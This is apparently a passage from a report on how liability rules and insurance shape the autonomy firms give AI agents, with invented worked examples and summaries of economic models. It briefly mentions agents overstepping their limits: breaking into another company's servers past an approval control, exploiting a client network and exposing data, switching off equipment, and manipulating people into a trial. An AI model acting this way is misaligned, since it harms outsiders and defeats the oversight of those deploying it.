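The jury in *Benavides* judged an autonomy setting after a death, but liability also affects which settings firms choose beforehand, because a firm that expects to pay for its agent's mistakes has a reason to supervise it. A firm that expects to pay for only a few of those mistakes may grant more autonomy than is best when harm to everyone is counted (*over-delegation*), while one that expects to pay too much may grant less (*under-delegation*).

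### One firm, three levels

Suppose the events firm is deciding how closely to supervise its booking agent for the coming year. The figures below are invented and in thousands of dollars. V is the value of the agent's work to the firm, minus the cost of supervision. H is the *expected harm* to outsiders, which is the sum of all possible losses, each multiplied by its probability.

| Level | V | H | V − H |
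|---|---|---|---|
| *Full approval*: staff approve every action | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| *High-impact approval*: staff approve only high-impact actions | 160 | 30 | 130 |
| *Later review*: staff check the log afterwards | 190 | 80 | 110 |

High-impact approval is best for society because it leaves the largest benefit after subtracting the harm, V − H. The firm subtracts only what it expects to pay, so if it expects to pay a share *s* of the harm, it chooses the level with the highest V − sH.

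Moving from high-impact approval to later review adds 30 to the benefit and 50 to the harm, so the firm makes that move if 30 is more than 50s, or when s is below 0.6. Moving from full approval to high-impact approval adds 60 to the benefit and 20 to the harm, so the firm does that unless s is above 3. When s is between 0.6 and 3, the firm chooses high-impact approval, which is best for society.

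That range is wide only because the firm has three options. If it could adjust its supervision more finely, for example by setting a spending limit above which the agent must ask for approval, almost any value of s other than 1 would shift its choice a little.

The events firm is the authorising party, so its choice depends on its own share of the liability. If courts always divided the harm equally between the firm and Y, victims would recover everything, but the firm's share would be 0.5 and it would choose later review. Y could correct this by charging more for looser settings, or by not offering them, but only if it knew enough about how the firm used the agent.

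### Why a firm may pay less, or more, than the harm

Insolvency is the simplest reason for a low s. An H of 80 might be a one-in-a-thousand chance of an $80 million loss. A firm with only $20 million cannot lose more than that, so its expected payment is 20 and its s is 0.25.

Contracts also lower s for a company that can impose a cap or a disclaimer. The Future of Life Institute claims in its product liability bill that developers of the most capable models routinely use contracts to shift liability to downstream companies, which have little ability to test the model. If this advocacy group is right, the party with the most influence over the model's general behaviour has the low share.

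Many victims also cannot prove their case, because developers hold most of the evidence. The law professor Tschider argues that the distance between the makers of AI products and the people they harm obscures where a fault began and makes victims less likely to recover damages. If the law does not cover a kind of loss, as with much purely financial harm, the firm pays nothing for it.

Individual users may respond to liability even less than firms do. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, considers consumers almost impossible to deter, partly because their health and disability insurers do not charge them more for using a risky AI product. Logue's argument concerns users' own injuries, but it suggests that liability would seldom lead someone like Alice to choose a stricter setting.

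Punitive damages can push s above 1. The *Benavides* jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million for a crash that cost the victims about $129 million, which would make s roughly 1.9 for that crash if the verdict survives the appeal. But a firm sets its policy based on all its accidents, including those for which it pays nothing. If only one victim in four recovered damages, awards of four times the loss would bring the firm's average s to 1. One large award is therefore weak evidence that a firm faces too much liability.

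The perfection tax that Geistfeld (2026) describes in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* can have a similar effect. Adding a safety rule that cannot work every time lowers H but raises s, so a firm might do better without the rule.

A firm may also be blamed more for an AI's error than for the same error by an employee. Suppose a clerk causes expected harm of 20 and an agent doing the same job causes 10. If the firm bears half the cost of the clerk's errors and one and a half times the cost of the agent's, the clerk costs it 10 and the agent 15, so it would keep the clerk, who does twice the harm. It is unclear how often this happens. But in several of the accidents that Elish studied, the press and officials were quicker to blame the human operator than the machine.

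*The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for running autonomous agents on a blockchain, predicts that if an agent's creator or operator bears full liability, it will keep tight control and limit what the agent can achieve. Some control is worthwhile, though, and in the example above a firm with full liability (s = 1) still lets its agent take most actions without approval. Full liability is more likely to cause under-delegation in a small firm, which may give up a worthwhile use because a single accident could ruin it. Insurance could help such a firm without removing its incentive to take care, provided that premiums depend on how the agent behaves, which *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) tries to measure.

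### If nobody pays for surprises

So far s has been the same at every level, but it probably falls as autonomy rises. An agent that works without approvals has more chances to carry out a plan nobody expected, and under the UKJT's test the developer and deployer may escape liability for kinds of act that nobody could have foreseen. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the events firm pays 90% of the harm under full approval, 70% under high-impact approval and 30% under later review:

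| Level | V | H | Firm pays | Left for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full approval | 100 | 10 | 9 | 91 |
| High-impact approval | 160 | 30 | 21 | 139 |
| Later review | 190 | 80 | 24 | 166 |

The firm now chooses later review. Moving from high-impact approval adds 50 to the harm but only 3 to what the firm pays, because most of the extra harm goes uncompensated. Paying a constant 70% of the harm would have kept the firm at high-impact approval. To keep it there, the law would have to make it pay at least 64% of the harm under later review as well.

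Published failures should gradually raise that percentage by making more kinds of harm foreseeable. Under a proposed rule called manufacturer residual liability, the manufacturer would pay when neither the operator nor the victim was negligent. This would close more of the gap for the manufacturer, but not for the deployer who chose the setting.

*Product Safety in the Age of AI* (Chen and Hua, 2024) studies a related problem, in which some harm is too large for anyone to pay for. It models semi-autonomous products, such as self-driving vehicles, that cause ordinary accidents but may also create an extreme risk of large-scale harm. Firms choose too much autonomy because full liability for the extreme harm is impractical. Chen and Hua find that making firms pay more than the actual harm in ordinary accidents can correct this and benefit society, even if firms then do less research.

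Suppose the events firm causes ordinary harm of 10, 30 and 50 at the three levels, and later review adds 30 of extreme harm that the firm will never pay for. If the firm pays for ordinary harm in full, it is left with 90, 130 and 140, and chooses later review. If it pays double, it is left with 80, 100 and 90, and chooses high-impact approval. Any multiple between 1.5 and 3 would lead to the same choice.

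The remedy depends on ordinary harm rising with autonomy, so that heavier damages make the riskier level less attractive to the firm. It fails when surprises are uncompensated, because what the firm pays hardly rises between high-impact approval and later review. No multiple of damages makes the firm choose high-impact approval. It stays at later review when damages are doubled or multiplied by five, and switches to full approval when they are multiplied by more than six.

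Chen and Hua also find that a well-designed liability rule can produce the right levels of autonomy and research if the research reduces an AI's risks in general, but that no liability rule achieves both if the research is aimed only at the extreme risk. The version published in *The Economic Journal* adds that regulation limiting the extreme risk can do better.

Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* similarly proposes that courts make a firm pay for the uninsurable risk it created as well as the harm it caused. In its example, an AI system manipulates people into joining a dangerous drug trial. The firm would pay for the participants' injuries and, because the case was a "near miss" for a much larger catastrophe, for that risk too. Courts would find it difficult to put a consistent price on a disaster that never happened.

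### Taking care and doing less

In 1980 the economist Steven Shavell distinguished between how carefully people do something and how much of it they do. A driver takes care by watching the road and keeping to the speed limit, and chooses an *activity level* by deciding how many miles to drive. Even careful drivers cause some accidents, so every extra mile adds a little expected harm.

Negligence law mostly affects how carefully people act. A court can ask whether a driver was speeding, but it rarely asks whether the trip was worth making, because it would need to know what the trip was worth to her. A driver who met the standard of care pays nothing for accidents, so she has no financial reason to consider the harm from extra trips. Under strict liability she pays for accidents even when she was careful, so she will make a trip only if it is worth more to her than the harm it may cause.

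An agent's autonomy level involves both. Suppose a court decides that high-impact approval is the least supervision a reasonable firm would provide. The events firm then pays nothing at that level and is left with 160. If it chose later review, it would pay in full and be left with 110. Negligence law therefore works well here, provided the court chooses the right standard. If the court accepted later review as reasonable, the firm would keep 190 and outsiders would bear the 80.

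Even with the right standard, the firm may use the agent too much. Suppose it could add a second line of work, also under high-impact approval, that is worth 20 to the firm and causes 30 of harm. Under negligence it pays for none of the harm, so it goes ahead. Under strict liability it would have to pay the 30, so it would decline. The same problem arises when a firm decides whether to run ten copies of an agent instead of one, or to leave it on all night. Courts can find some of these choices negligent, as when a firm gives an agent a task for which it is plainly unsuitable, but it is harder for a claimant to argue that 10,000 careful runs were too many.

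In *Which Liability Laws for Robots?*, Langlais and Li (2025) show formally how negligence and strict liability can produce the same care but different activity. In their model, a single company makes robots that work autonomously in circumstances known in advance and hand control to the user in all others. The maker is responsible for accidents in autonomous mode, and the user for the rest. The 2024 working paper assumes that courts know exactly how much care is right, so each party takes that much care under either rule.

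But the rules lead to different sales and different spending on research to make the robots autonomous more of the time. For any given amount of research, Langlais and Li find that sales are highest when negligence applies to both maker and user and lowest when strict liability applies to both. Under negligence, the victims of unavoidable accidents bear the cost, which makes robots cheaper to sell and own. Moving the maker from negligence to strict liability also reduces research. Moving users to strict liability reduces sales and research while the market is small but increases both once it is large, because users who must pay for their own accidents will pay more for a robot that is autonomous more of the time.

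The published conclusion is that extensive use of strict liability "never dominates". This finding concerns sales and autonomy, and higher sales can mean more uncompensated victims. The working paper's model does not give a general ranking of the rules by their benefit to society. A monopolist already tends to sell too few robots, so a rule that raises its costs looks worse in this model than it might in a competitive market. Strict liability for both parties gives the ideal amount of research if a regulator fixes the number of robots sold and the maker can charge each buyer the most that buyer would pay, but these conditions are hard to meet.

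### When the human stops paying attention

Approval at any level is a weaker safeguard when the approver is not paying attention. Obidzinski and Oytana (2024) model this problem in *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules*. A manufacturer sells an AI system, such as a partly self-driving car, that handles most situations and leaves the rest to its user. The more the system handles, the less attention the user pays, so more harm results each time the user has to step in. The paper assumes this effect, based on earlier research into how people monitor automated systems, and does not measure it.

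Some users, whom they call sophisticated, know that their attention will slip. Naive users do not. Each intervention also costs the user 40 in effort, and the paper illustrates the result with these invented figures:

| Autonomy | How often the user must step in | Harm each time | Development cost | Total cost to society | Maker's profit, no liability | Maker's profit, strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
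| None | Always | 10 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 60% | 20 | 5 | 41 | 11 | −1 |
| High | 20% | 30 | 25 | 39 | 7 | 1 |

Expected harm is 10 without the AI, 12 with low autonomy and 6 with high autonomy. Low autonomy is more dangerous than no AI because users still step in often but no longer concentrate.

High autonomy costs society least, but a maker with no liability earns more from low autonomy because it does not pay for the extra harm low autonomy causes. Under strict liability, the maker earns more from high autonomy. Both comparisons assume a price low enough for naive users, who will pay only for the effort they save. Under strict liability, the maker can raise its profit on the high-autonomy version from 1 to 2 by charging a price that only sophisticated users will accept. In the example, 75% of users are sophisticated, so the other 25% would go without.

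The paper's figures imply a worse result for strict liability than the paper reports. Under strict liability, the maker would earn even more, 5.5, by selling the *low*-autonomy version to sophisticated users for 26, and the total cost to society would be 44.5. With no liability, the maker would sell low autonomy to everyone, at a cost to society of 41. It would have to charge 14, two less than the paper assumes, because sophisticated users allow for their own inattention, but low autonomy would still be its best choice. Strict liability therefore improves the outcome in this example only if something keeps the price low.

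Obidzinski and Oytana also consider users who all know their limits and can make an effort to be more attentive. In that case, it is best for the manufacturer to bear no liability. Buyers who expect to pay damages will pay less for a risky product, so the manufacturer already has a reason to make it safer, and bearing the liability makes users more attentive. But the more autonomous the system is, the less liability affects users' attention. Threatening an approver with liability may therefore have the least effect where an agent seldom asks for approval.

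The conclusion changes if users trust the AI too much. In Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, a person makes a decision after receiving a prediction from an AI. Full user liability is again best if users judge the AI's accuracy correctly. If they overestimate it, giving the manufacturer a larger share of liability can be better, because it reduces the profit from users' mistake and may lead users to rely more on their own judgement.

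### Who will check the answer?

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) studies a similar decision, in which an expert chooses whether to check an AI's work. For example, a doctor must choose between an established drug and a risky operation, and an AI system recommends one. The recommendation may be a *hallucination*, a plausible but false output. The doctor can spend time checking it but may still miss the error. The developer can spend money to make the system more accurate than the publicly available technology, but customers cannot see whether it has done so.

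If the operator (the doctor) is liable, the doctor bears the whole cost of a mistake and checks as often as is best for society. The developer then spends nothing extra on accuracy, because it pays no damages and customers will not pay more for accuracy they cannot see. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, but the doctor has a reason to follow the AI without checking, because the developer will pay for any harm.

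De Chiara and colleagues conclude that operator liability can be the better rule only if it leads operators to check the AI. Under their formulas, with the invented values from one of their graphs, a liable operator ignores the AI if it is reliable less than about 14% of the time, checks it between 14% and 89%, and follows it unchecked above that. If the developer is liable instead, the operator never checks. In this example, operator liability is better for society until the existing technology is about 65% reliable. Above that, the extra investment a liable developer makes is worth more than the operator's checks.

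An expert's reputation suffers after a disaster no matter who pays the damages. An expert who cares greatly about reputation may therefore avoid AI altogether when the developer is liable, because they know they would not bother to check it. Better technology can also make outcomes worse for a time if it leads people to stop checking the system before it is reliable enough to use unchecked.

A compromise would make the developer pay only if the operator had checked. Operators would then check more than is useful, partly to shift liability to the developer. Developers could also try to influence who is liable. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) describes how they might design both the medical recommendations and the records on which their future liability depends.

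In the events firm's case, this might mean adding an approval screen that staff click through without reading. Suppose the screen reduces the benefit of later review from 190 to 185 and leaves the harm at 80, but makes the firm appear to supervise the agent more closely than it does, which persuades courts to charge it for only a quarter of the harm. The firm is left with 165, more than the 130 it would have from real high-impact approval with full liability.

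### Why the models disagree

Looking at how each step up in autonomy changes the harm makes the results easier to reconcile. A firm that pays only a share s of the harm ignores the remaining 1 − s, so it tends to over-delegate when the step increases harm and under-delegate when the step reduces it. Suppose a more autonomous, more reliable agent would lower the events firm's V from 160 to 150 and its H from 30 to 10. Society would gain 10, but with an s of 0.3 the firm's payoff, V − sH, would fall from 151 to 147, so it would keep the less autonomous, more harmful agent.

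| Model | Source of the harm | Assumption that matters most | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obidzinski and Oytana (2024) | Harm occurs only when the user has to step in | Some buyers do not foresee their own inattention | Without liability, the maker provides too little autonomy |
| Chen and Hua | Ordinary failures and a rare extreme risk | No one can pay in full for extreme harm | Firms provide too much autonomy unless ordinary damages exceed the harm |
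| De Chiara and colleagues | The operator acts on an AI error | Customers cannot see what the developer spends on accuracy | Operator liability is useful only if operators check |
| Langlais and Li | Careful makers and users still have accidents | One company controls the price | Strict liability for everyone is never clearly best |

Obidzinski and Oytana's assumption fits Alice's assistant poorly, because the assistant did its harm when she was *not* involved. Chen and Hua's concern about harm that nobody will pay for fits better. An agent that resets passwords might be the opposite case, if tired staff make more mistakes than the software.

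De Chiara and colleagues also find that operator liability is always the best rule when customers can see how accurate the system is. Trustworthy outside testing would therefore strengthen the case for making deployers liable. That case also assumes the deployer can pay, so the problem of insolvency remains.

### What firms have done

All four models are theoretical, and their numbers are invented. The closest to a direct test is *AI devices and liability* (Boun My, Jacob and Lefebvre, 2024), a laboratory experiment in which participants played an AI provider, a producer and a consumer. Making the provider and the producer liable reduced their misbehaviour. This supports the basic assumption that people respond to liability, but unlike firms, the participants had no legal department or insurer and little to lose.

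Evidence from companies is mostly indirect. Critics of American product liability have long argued that high damages stop firms from developing new products that are riskier but better. That argument is about whether a product exists, but a firm deploying an agent must also decide how many approvals to require. According to Anthropic's figures, experienced users of Claude Code let it run with fewer approvals, but that may be only because they have learned to trust it. Dayos gave its agent less autonomy where mistakes would be serious, as a firm with a high s would, but it could have done so just to keep its customers.

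In September 2023 Microsoft chose to bear more of the losses from copyright claims by promising to protect paying customers who faced such claims over what its AI software generated. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can attract customers and commit Microsoft to spending more on preventing infringement. This is an example of a developer competing by accepting liability, but it concerns copyright, not how much freedom customers give their agents.

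No published study appears to have compared the autonomy levels that similar firms choose under different liability rules. Such a study may soon be possible in Europe, because countries there are adopting the new product liability directive at different times, and Finland and Germany treat undiscoverable defects differently. A researcher could compare the default settings that developers offer in each country. The comparison would work best for agents that control physical equipment, because the directive does not cover purely financial loss.

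## What will insurers cover?

A firm with liability insurance pays a known premium instead of an unpredictable bill for harm. How much autonomy it gives its AI agents therefore depends partly on what its policies cover and whether the premium rises when staff supervise them less.

### Existing policies and "silent" cover

A business such as the events firm may hold four policies relevant to an agent's mistakes. *General liability* insurance covers injuries to other people, damage to their property, and wrongs such as defamation. *Professional indemnity* insurance, which Americans call errors and omissions or E&O, covers clients' losses from mistakes in the firm's work. *Cyber* insurance covers losses from security incidents, including lost business, data recovery and legal costs. *Directors' and officers'* insurance (D&O) covers claims against the people who run the company.

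Until recently, few of these policies mentioned AI. Insurers paid for AI losses because the wording didn't exclude them, which coverage lawyers call *silent AI*, according to Lyons's *Arising Out of AI?* (2026). The name copies "silent cyber". About twenty years ago, insurers realised that ordinary policies were covering hacking losses they had never priced, so they added exclusions and began selling cyber insurance separately.

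Silent cover can still be valuable. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reports that brokers generally expected existing policies to respond to most of the AI failures seen so far, such as hallucinations and copyright violations. Courts also tend to read ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favour. But each policy has its own weak point:

| What happens | Policy most likely to respond | Likely dispute |
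|---|---|---|
| The agent switches off a cold store and spoils a caterer's food | General liability | Was it an accident? |
| The agent breaks into Z's servers | Cyber or E&O | Does the policy cover an attack *by* the firm's own software? |
| The agent gives a client wrong advice about a venue | E&O | Was the advice part of the services the policy lists? |
| Shareholders sue because directors exaggerated what the agent could do | D&O | Did the directors know the claims were false? |

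### An accident that somebody authorised

The standard American general liability policy covers harm from an "occurrence", meaning an accident, and excludes harm that the policyholder expected or intended. After the cold store incident, an insurer might object that the events firm deliberately let its agent run without approval.

That objection would also rule out cover for car crashes, since every driver deliberately chooses to drive. In *Liberty Surplus v. Ledesma & Meyer* (2018), a construction company's employee had abused a student, who sued the company for careless hiring and supervision. California's Supreme Court held that the harm could be an accident from the company's point of view, although the employee had acted deliberately. On that reasoning, the events firm is covered if it did not expect the food to spoil, even if the agent switched off the cold store as part of its plan.

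The firm's position would be weaker if its logs showed that the agent had already switched off equipment twice and nobody had changed the setting. Even then, the harm could be foreseeable without being expected. A negligence claim requires foreseeable harm, so if foreseeability alone defeated cover, liability insurance would never pay for carelessness.

Cyber cover usually depends on a security event, such as unauthorised access. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) gives the example of a company that lets an agent into its network to fix weaknesses. The agent exploits one of them, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data. There is no outside attacker, and perhaps no unauthorised access at the outset. Some insurers may also decide that a costly choice by an agent working as designed is not a cyber event.

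### Lost money and identical errors

General liability policies mostly do not pay for purely financial loss, and the standard American wording does not treat electronic data as tangible property. The events firm's policy might therefore pay for the caterer's food, but not for Z's downtime or the money identity thieves took. Technology E&O policies are more useful for such losses. Trout notes they might cover a claim if a carelessly built agent gives wrong information, introduces a bug or makes a transaction in breach of contract. They suit Y, which sells technology, better than they suit the events firm.

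Liability insurance also pays victims only when the policyholder is liable to them. Insurers of self-driving cars in Britain have to pay regardless of who was at fault because a statute requires it. If a court finds that nobody could have foreseen the break-in, the events firm's insurer may pay the firm's lawyers while the strangers receive nothing.

When one flaw causes many errors, the payout depends on how many events the insurer counts. Policies typically limit the payment for each event and subtract a *deductible*, the part of a loss that the policyholder bears. Suppose a policy pays up to $1 million per event and $5 million a year, with a deductible of $10,000 per event:

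| Losses | Insurer pays if they are one event | Insurer pays if each error is an event |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 errors costing $2,000 each | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| 10 errors costing $500,000 each | $1,000,000 | $4,900,000 |

The policyholder would want small errors counted together and large ones counted separately. Trout describes an easy case, a data breach that affects 100,000 customers and leads to 50 lawsuits. The breach counts as one event, so a $5 million limit applies to all the lawsuits together. An agent's errors may have less in common. They might share a flaw in the model, or only an approval setting that someone chose months earlier. Whether they count as one event would depend on how closely the policy's wording ties an event to its cause.

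### The new exclusions

In January 2026 Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO) introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Most American general liability policies are based on ISO's forms. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the broadest exclusion, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and CG 35 08 applies to policies for products and completed work.

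All three exclusions apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, which the Insurance Services Office (ISO) defines as a machine-learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses, including text and code. The events firm might argue that switching off a cold store creates no content. But CG 35 08, in ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), refers to harm arising from the system itself as well as from its content, so it probably applies to an agent that runs on a language model.

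The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion in its D&O, E&O and fiduciary policies. It applies to claims arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone (quoted in the National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*). It also excludes claims about a company's own AI procedures, so directors could lose cover for a claim that they had approved lax supervision rules.

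It is unclear how many policies now contain such terms. In July Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, did not know how many insurers were adopting them. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that insurers that have filed an exclusion with regulators can add it at a later renewal, perhaps with little notice. In November *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reported Erin Kenneally's view that many companies had lost cover for AI without buying a replacement. Kenneally has a commercial interest in this gap in cover, because her company aims to sell underwriters evidence about AI risks.

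Insurers elsewhere have been less eager to exclude AI. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are writing AI cover into their policies. Most cyber insurers are also clarifying their wording rather than adding exclusions, according to Claims Journal. QBE, for instance, still covers conventional cyber incidents caused by AI. Some in the industry are discussing exclusions for cases where one model's failure affects many companies at once.

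Neither the ISO forms nor Berkley's exclusion distinguishes between an agent that needs staff approval for every action and one that runs alone. A solvent firm that loses its cover has more reason to be careful at every level of autonomy, but the victims of a small uninsured firm may recover little.

In July a policyholders' lawyer told Insurance Journal that no leading case had yet shown how courts would interpret the exclusions. By early December there appeared to be no reported ruling on them, and no reported claim paid under a policy written specifically for AI agents. However, the chief executive of Testudo, a start-up that sells AI cover, told S&P Global that traditional insurers were already paying AI-related claims "silently".

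### Policies written for AI

Munich Re's aiSure, AXA XL and the start-up Armilla cover specific AI problems, such as underperforming models, hallucinations and intellectual property claims. Testudo's policy covers harm that a company's generative AI causes. In November 2026 Cowbell launched a liability policy for small firms that use agents (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*).

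The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) ties insurance to its own safety standard, AIUC-1. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* reports that, at its launch in 2025, the company claimed its policies covered losses of up to $50 million and were backed by established insurers. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, the standard requires firms to have safeguards that stop an agent's tools from taking unauthorised actions or making decisions beyond their intended scope, and to have outside experts test the tools at least every three months.

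ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, announced the first policy based on the standard after its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. Its example of an insurable risk is an agent that gives a customer wrong information. The announcement does not give the policy's limit, deductible or exclusions, so it is unclear whether the policy would cover something as strange as a break-in.

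No insurer appears to publish a premium that varies with an agent's autonomy level or with human approval. Supervision affects cover mainly through the policy's conditions. Ropes & Gray reports that some insurers require companies to disclose how they use and govern AI, which can determine whether the policy responds at all, and that others cap AI payouts below the policy's overall limit. Under AIUC-1, an assistant like Alice's might fail because its approval rule was only a sentence in a prompt. A test every three months would still miss a permission that an administrator had changed since the last one. *AI exclusions are spreading* (Insurance Business, 2026) reports that Harbor, a start-up that raised $10 million in 2026, wants to close that gap by monitoring a company's agents, blocking bad actions and insuring the remaining risk.

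### Could an underwriter price autonomy?

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose a formula that an underwriter could use. It splits the expected loss from each decision into three parts:

expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the chance that the system fails. P(H | F, A) is the chance that a failure becomes harm at automation level A, and E[S | H] is the average cost when harm occurs. In an invented example, a lender's AI system handles 1,000 credit applications a month:

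| | Little oversight | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure | 3% | 3% |
| Chance that a failure becomes harm | 85% | 15% |
| Average cost of a harm | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected loss per decision | $1,275 | $225 |

The model is equally reliable in both columns, so an insurer that looked only at accuracy would charge the same premium for each. Trout says insurers usually aim to pay out 40–60% of premiums in claims. At 50%, a premium based on the formula would be $2,550 per decision with little oversight and $450 with review. Reviewers, who cost $100,000 in the example, would save the lender $2.1 million a month in premiums.

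To estimate the middle term, an underwriter could look at how a firm runs its system. Srivastava and Sah score three things from 0 to 1: how far the system decides for itself, how hard it is for a person to override it, and how slowly anyone notices a failure. The highest of the three becomes the automation level. Alice's approval rule would give her agent a middling score for decisions, but nobody could override it or notice a problem while she slept, so its overall score would be close to 1. That score would describe the agent's autonomy that night more accurately than her instructions did.

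Nobody has tested the proposed framework on real claims, and the size of the autonomy effect is unknown. The framework assumes that the chance of failure does not depend on the automation level, although Srivastava and Sah accept that this may be wrong. An agent that works alone for longer may meet more unusual situations. Alice's agent also got past the control that was supposed to stop a failure from becoming harm, so the chance of a failure and the chance that it would cause harm were not separate.

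Srivastava and Sah's main real example is also weak. In 2012, faulty trading software cost Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes. They assume a maximum exposure of $500 million and infer that the chance of failure was about 98%, but one accident cannot show how likely it was.

### Can insurers restrain over-delegation?

Insurance can make over-delegation worse through *moral hazard*, the loss of a reason to take care once someone else pays. Trout asks when insurers' efforts to reduce losses outweigh this effect. The events firm's earlier figures, again in thousands of dollars, show why the premium matters. Suppose the firm is liable for all the harm and buys full cover:

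| Level | Left for the firm at a flat premium of 30 | Left for the firm if the premium equals expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Full approval | 70 | 90 |
| High-impact approval | 130 | 130 |
| Later review | 160 | 110 |

With a flat premium, the firm chooses later review, and the insurer collects 30 to cover harm of 80. If the premium follows the harm, the firm chooses high-impact approval, which is best for society. It would make the same choice if the insurer doubled every premium to cover its costs. An insurer that could not observe the autonomy level would have to leave the firm with more than 60% of the harm to get it to choose high-impact approval, and the firm would then have little insurance.

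Insurers have other tools besides price. Some cyber insurers refuse cover to companies without multi-factor authentication, a login that needs a second proof of identity. Trout suggests insurers could similarly require AI vendors to protect against *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions for an AI in the material it reads. Trout also cites a study of American drivers who accepted monitoring by their insurers and became 30% safer.

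Insurers seldom inspect small firms, because inspections cost too much relative to the premiums. Insurers entering a new market also tend to offer limited cover while they wait for claims data, sometimes at low prices to win customers. Flat premiums are therefore most likely while agents are new. Even pricing based only on a company's size and sector would make heavy users pay more, which would limit how much firms use agents, though not necessarily make them more careful.

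An insurer can also save money by helping its customers avoid liability rather than prevent harm. Trout cites research showing that cyber insurers have hired lawyers who keep damaging information from coming out. An insurer of agents might similarly advise a firm to keep fewer logs. Trout therefore prefers clear, strict liability, which leaves less to gain from legal manoeuvres.

Insurers also face correlated losses. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year, so an insurer covering them all expects to pay $10 million a year. If their agents fail independently, it will pay close to that in most years. If the agents all run on the same model and fail together, it may pay nothing for decades and then owe $1 billion at once. The formula that Srivastava and Sah propose gives the same expected loss in both cases.

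Trout's history of disasters suggests that insurers cope with dangers they have identified, even when the odds are uncertain. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 cost insurers about $3 billion but did not upset the market, partly because policies had limits and exclusions. Insurers had not priced in terrorism on the scale of the attacks of 11 September 2001, which cost them $32.5 billion. Chicago's O'Hare Airport then paid more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover as it had before. Emergent behaviour that nobody has yet seen is closer to the terrorism case.

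Trout concludes that insurance could improve safety most where accidents might be catastrophic, and much less where they are small and frequent. So there is little reason to expect insurers to supervise an ordinary booking agent closely. Trout works for AIUC, which did not fund the research but would benefit from more demand for AI insurance.

Even a well-designed policy does not help if the riskiest firms do not buy it. A firm that could pay only a quarter of a possible loss has little reason to buy full cover, because the premium would be at least four times what it would expect to pay uninsured. Trout therefore argues for compulsory insurance, but only for a few leading AI developers and specific catastrophic risks, with coverage limits of about $2 billion or more. Under this proposal, developers could not insure themselves through their own subsidiaries.

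### The nuclear precedent

This proposal draws on American nuclear power. Utilities largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers would not sell it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required utilities to carry insurance, concentrated liability, and provided government support for losses above the insured amount. Insurers formed a pool, American Nuclear Insurers, which sends engineers to inspect plants and adjusts premiums based on their findings.

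The pool had few accidents to learn from, but its premiums still contained useful information about risk. A 1981 study inferred from them that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of reactor operation. A government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate.

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) recommends a similar regime for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause or could easily have caused catastrophic losses. The developer alone would be liable, even without fault, up to a cap set by law. The cap would keep cover affordable, and having one liable party would let insurers commit more money to each risk. Trout expects that a cap far above, say, $200 billion would make developers scale back their work rather than take more care.

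Plant operators also formed their own mutual insurer, which requires its members to join an industry body that inspects plants and shares good practice. When one company ignored that body's warnings, the body alerted the company's board and the regulator, and the chief executive lost his job. AI developers might supervise one another in a similar way, since an accident at one could damage them all.

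The comparison with nuclear power is weaker on who should be liable. Price-Anderson concentrates the cost on the utilities that operate reactors, whereas Trout would make the developer of the AI model exclusively liable. A utility controls its plant every day, but a developer may not know that a customer has turned off every approval. If only the developer could be liable, the customer would have less reason to turn approvals back on, unless the developer or its insurer made them a condition of using the model. Trout argues that customers can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous. That may be true once an agent is running, but the customer may still have chosen how much autonomy it started with.

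## Who should bear the loss when everyone took care?

Suppose Alice's approval rule was a reasonable way to supervise her assistant, Y and the model's developer ran every test a competent engineer would run, and Z's security was sound, but the agent still broke in. Z lost $300,000 through the extra downtime, and identity thieves took $200,000 from the strangers. This invented $500,000 is a *residual loss*, harm that remains although every party took reasonable care. Liability insurance doesn't settle who should bear it, because an insurer pays victims only when its customer is liable. IMDA's group listed the question for further study.

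### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gave the problem its usual name. Matthias begins with ordinary objects. If a man burns down his house while using a candle properly, he is responsible, because everyone knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. On this account, an instruction manual transfers control to the operator by describing what the machine will do, so that the operator can decide how to use it.

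Learning machines upset this arrangement. Matthias imagined a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this. Such a machine learns by trial and error, so some mistakes are part of how it works, and a better engineer could not have removed them. Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control over the machine's act to be justly blamed or held liable for it. Society can stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a *responsibility gap*.

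Alice's position fits his account well, because Y's vague warning gave her no control over the agent.

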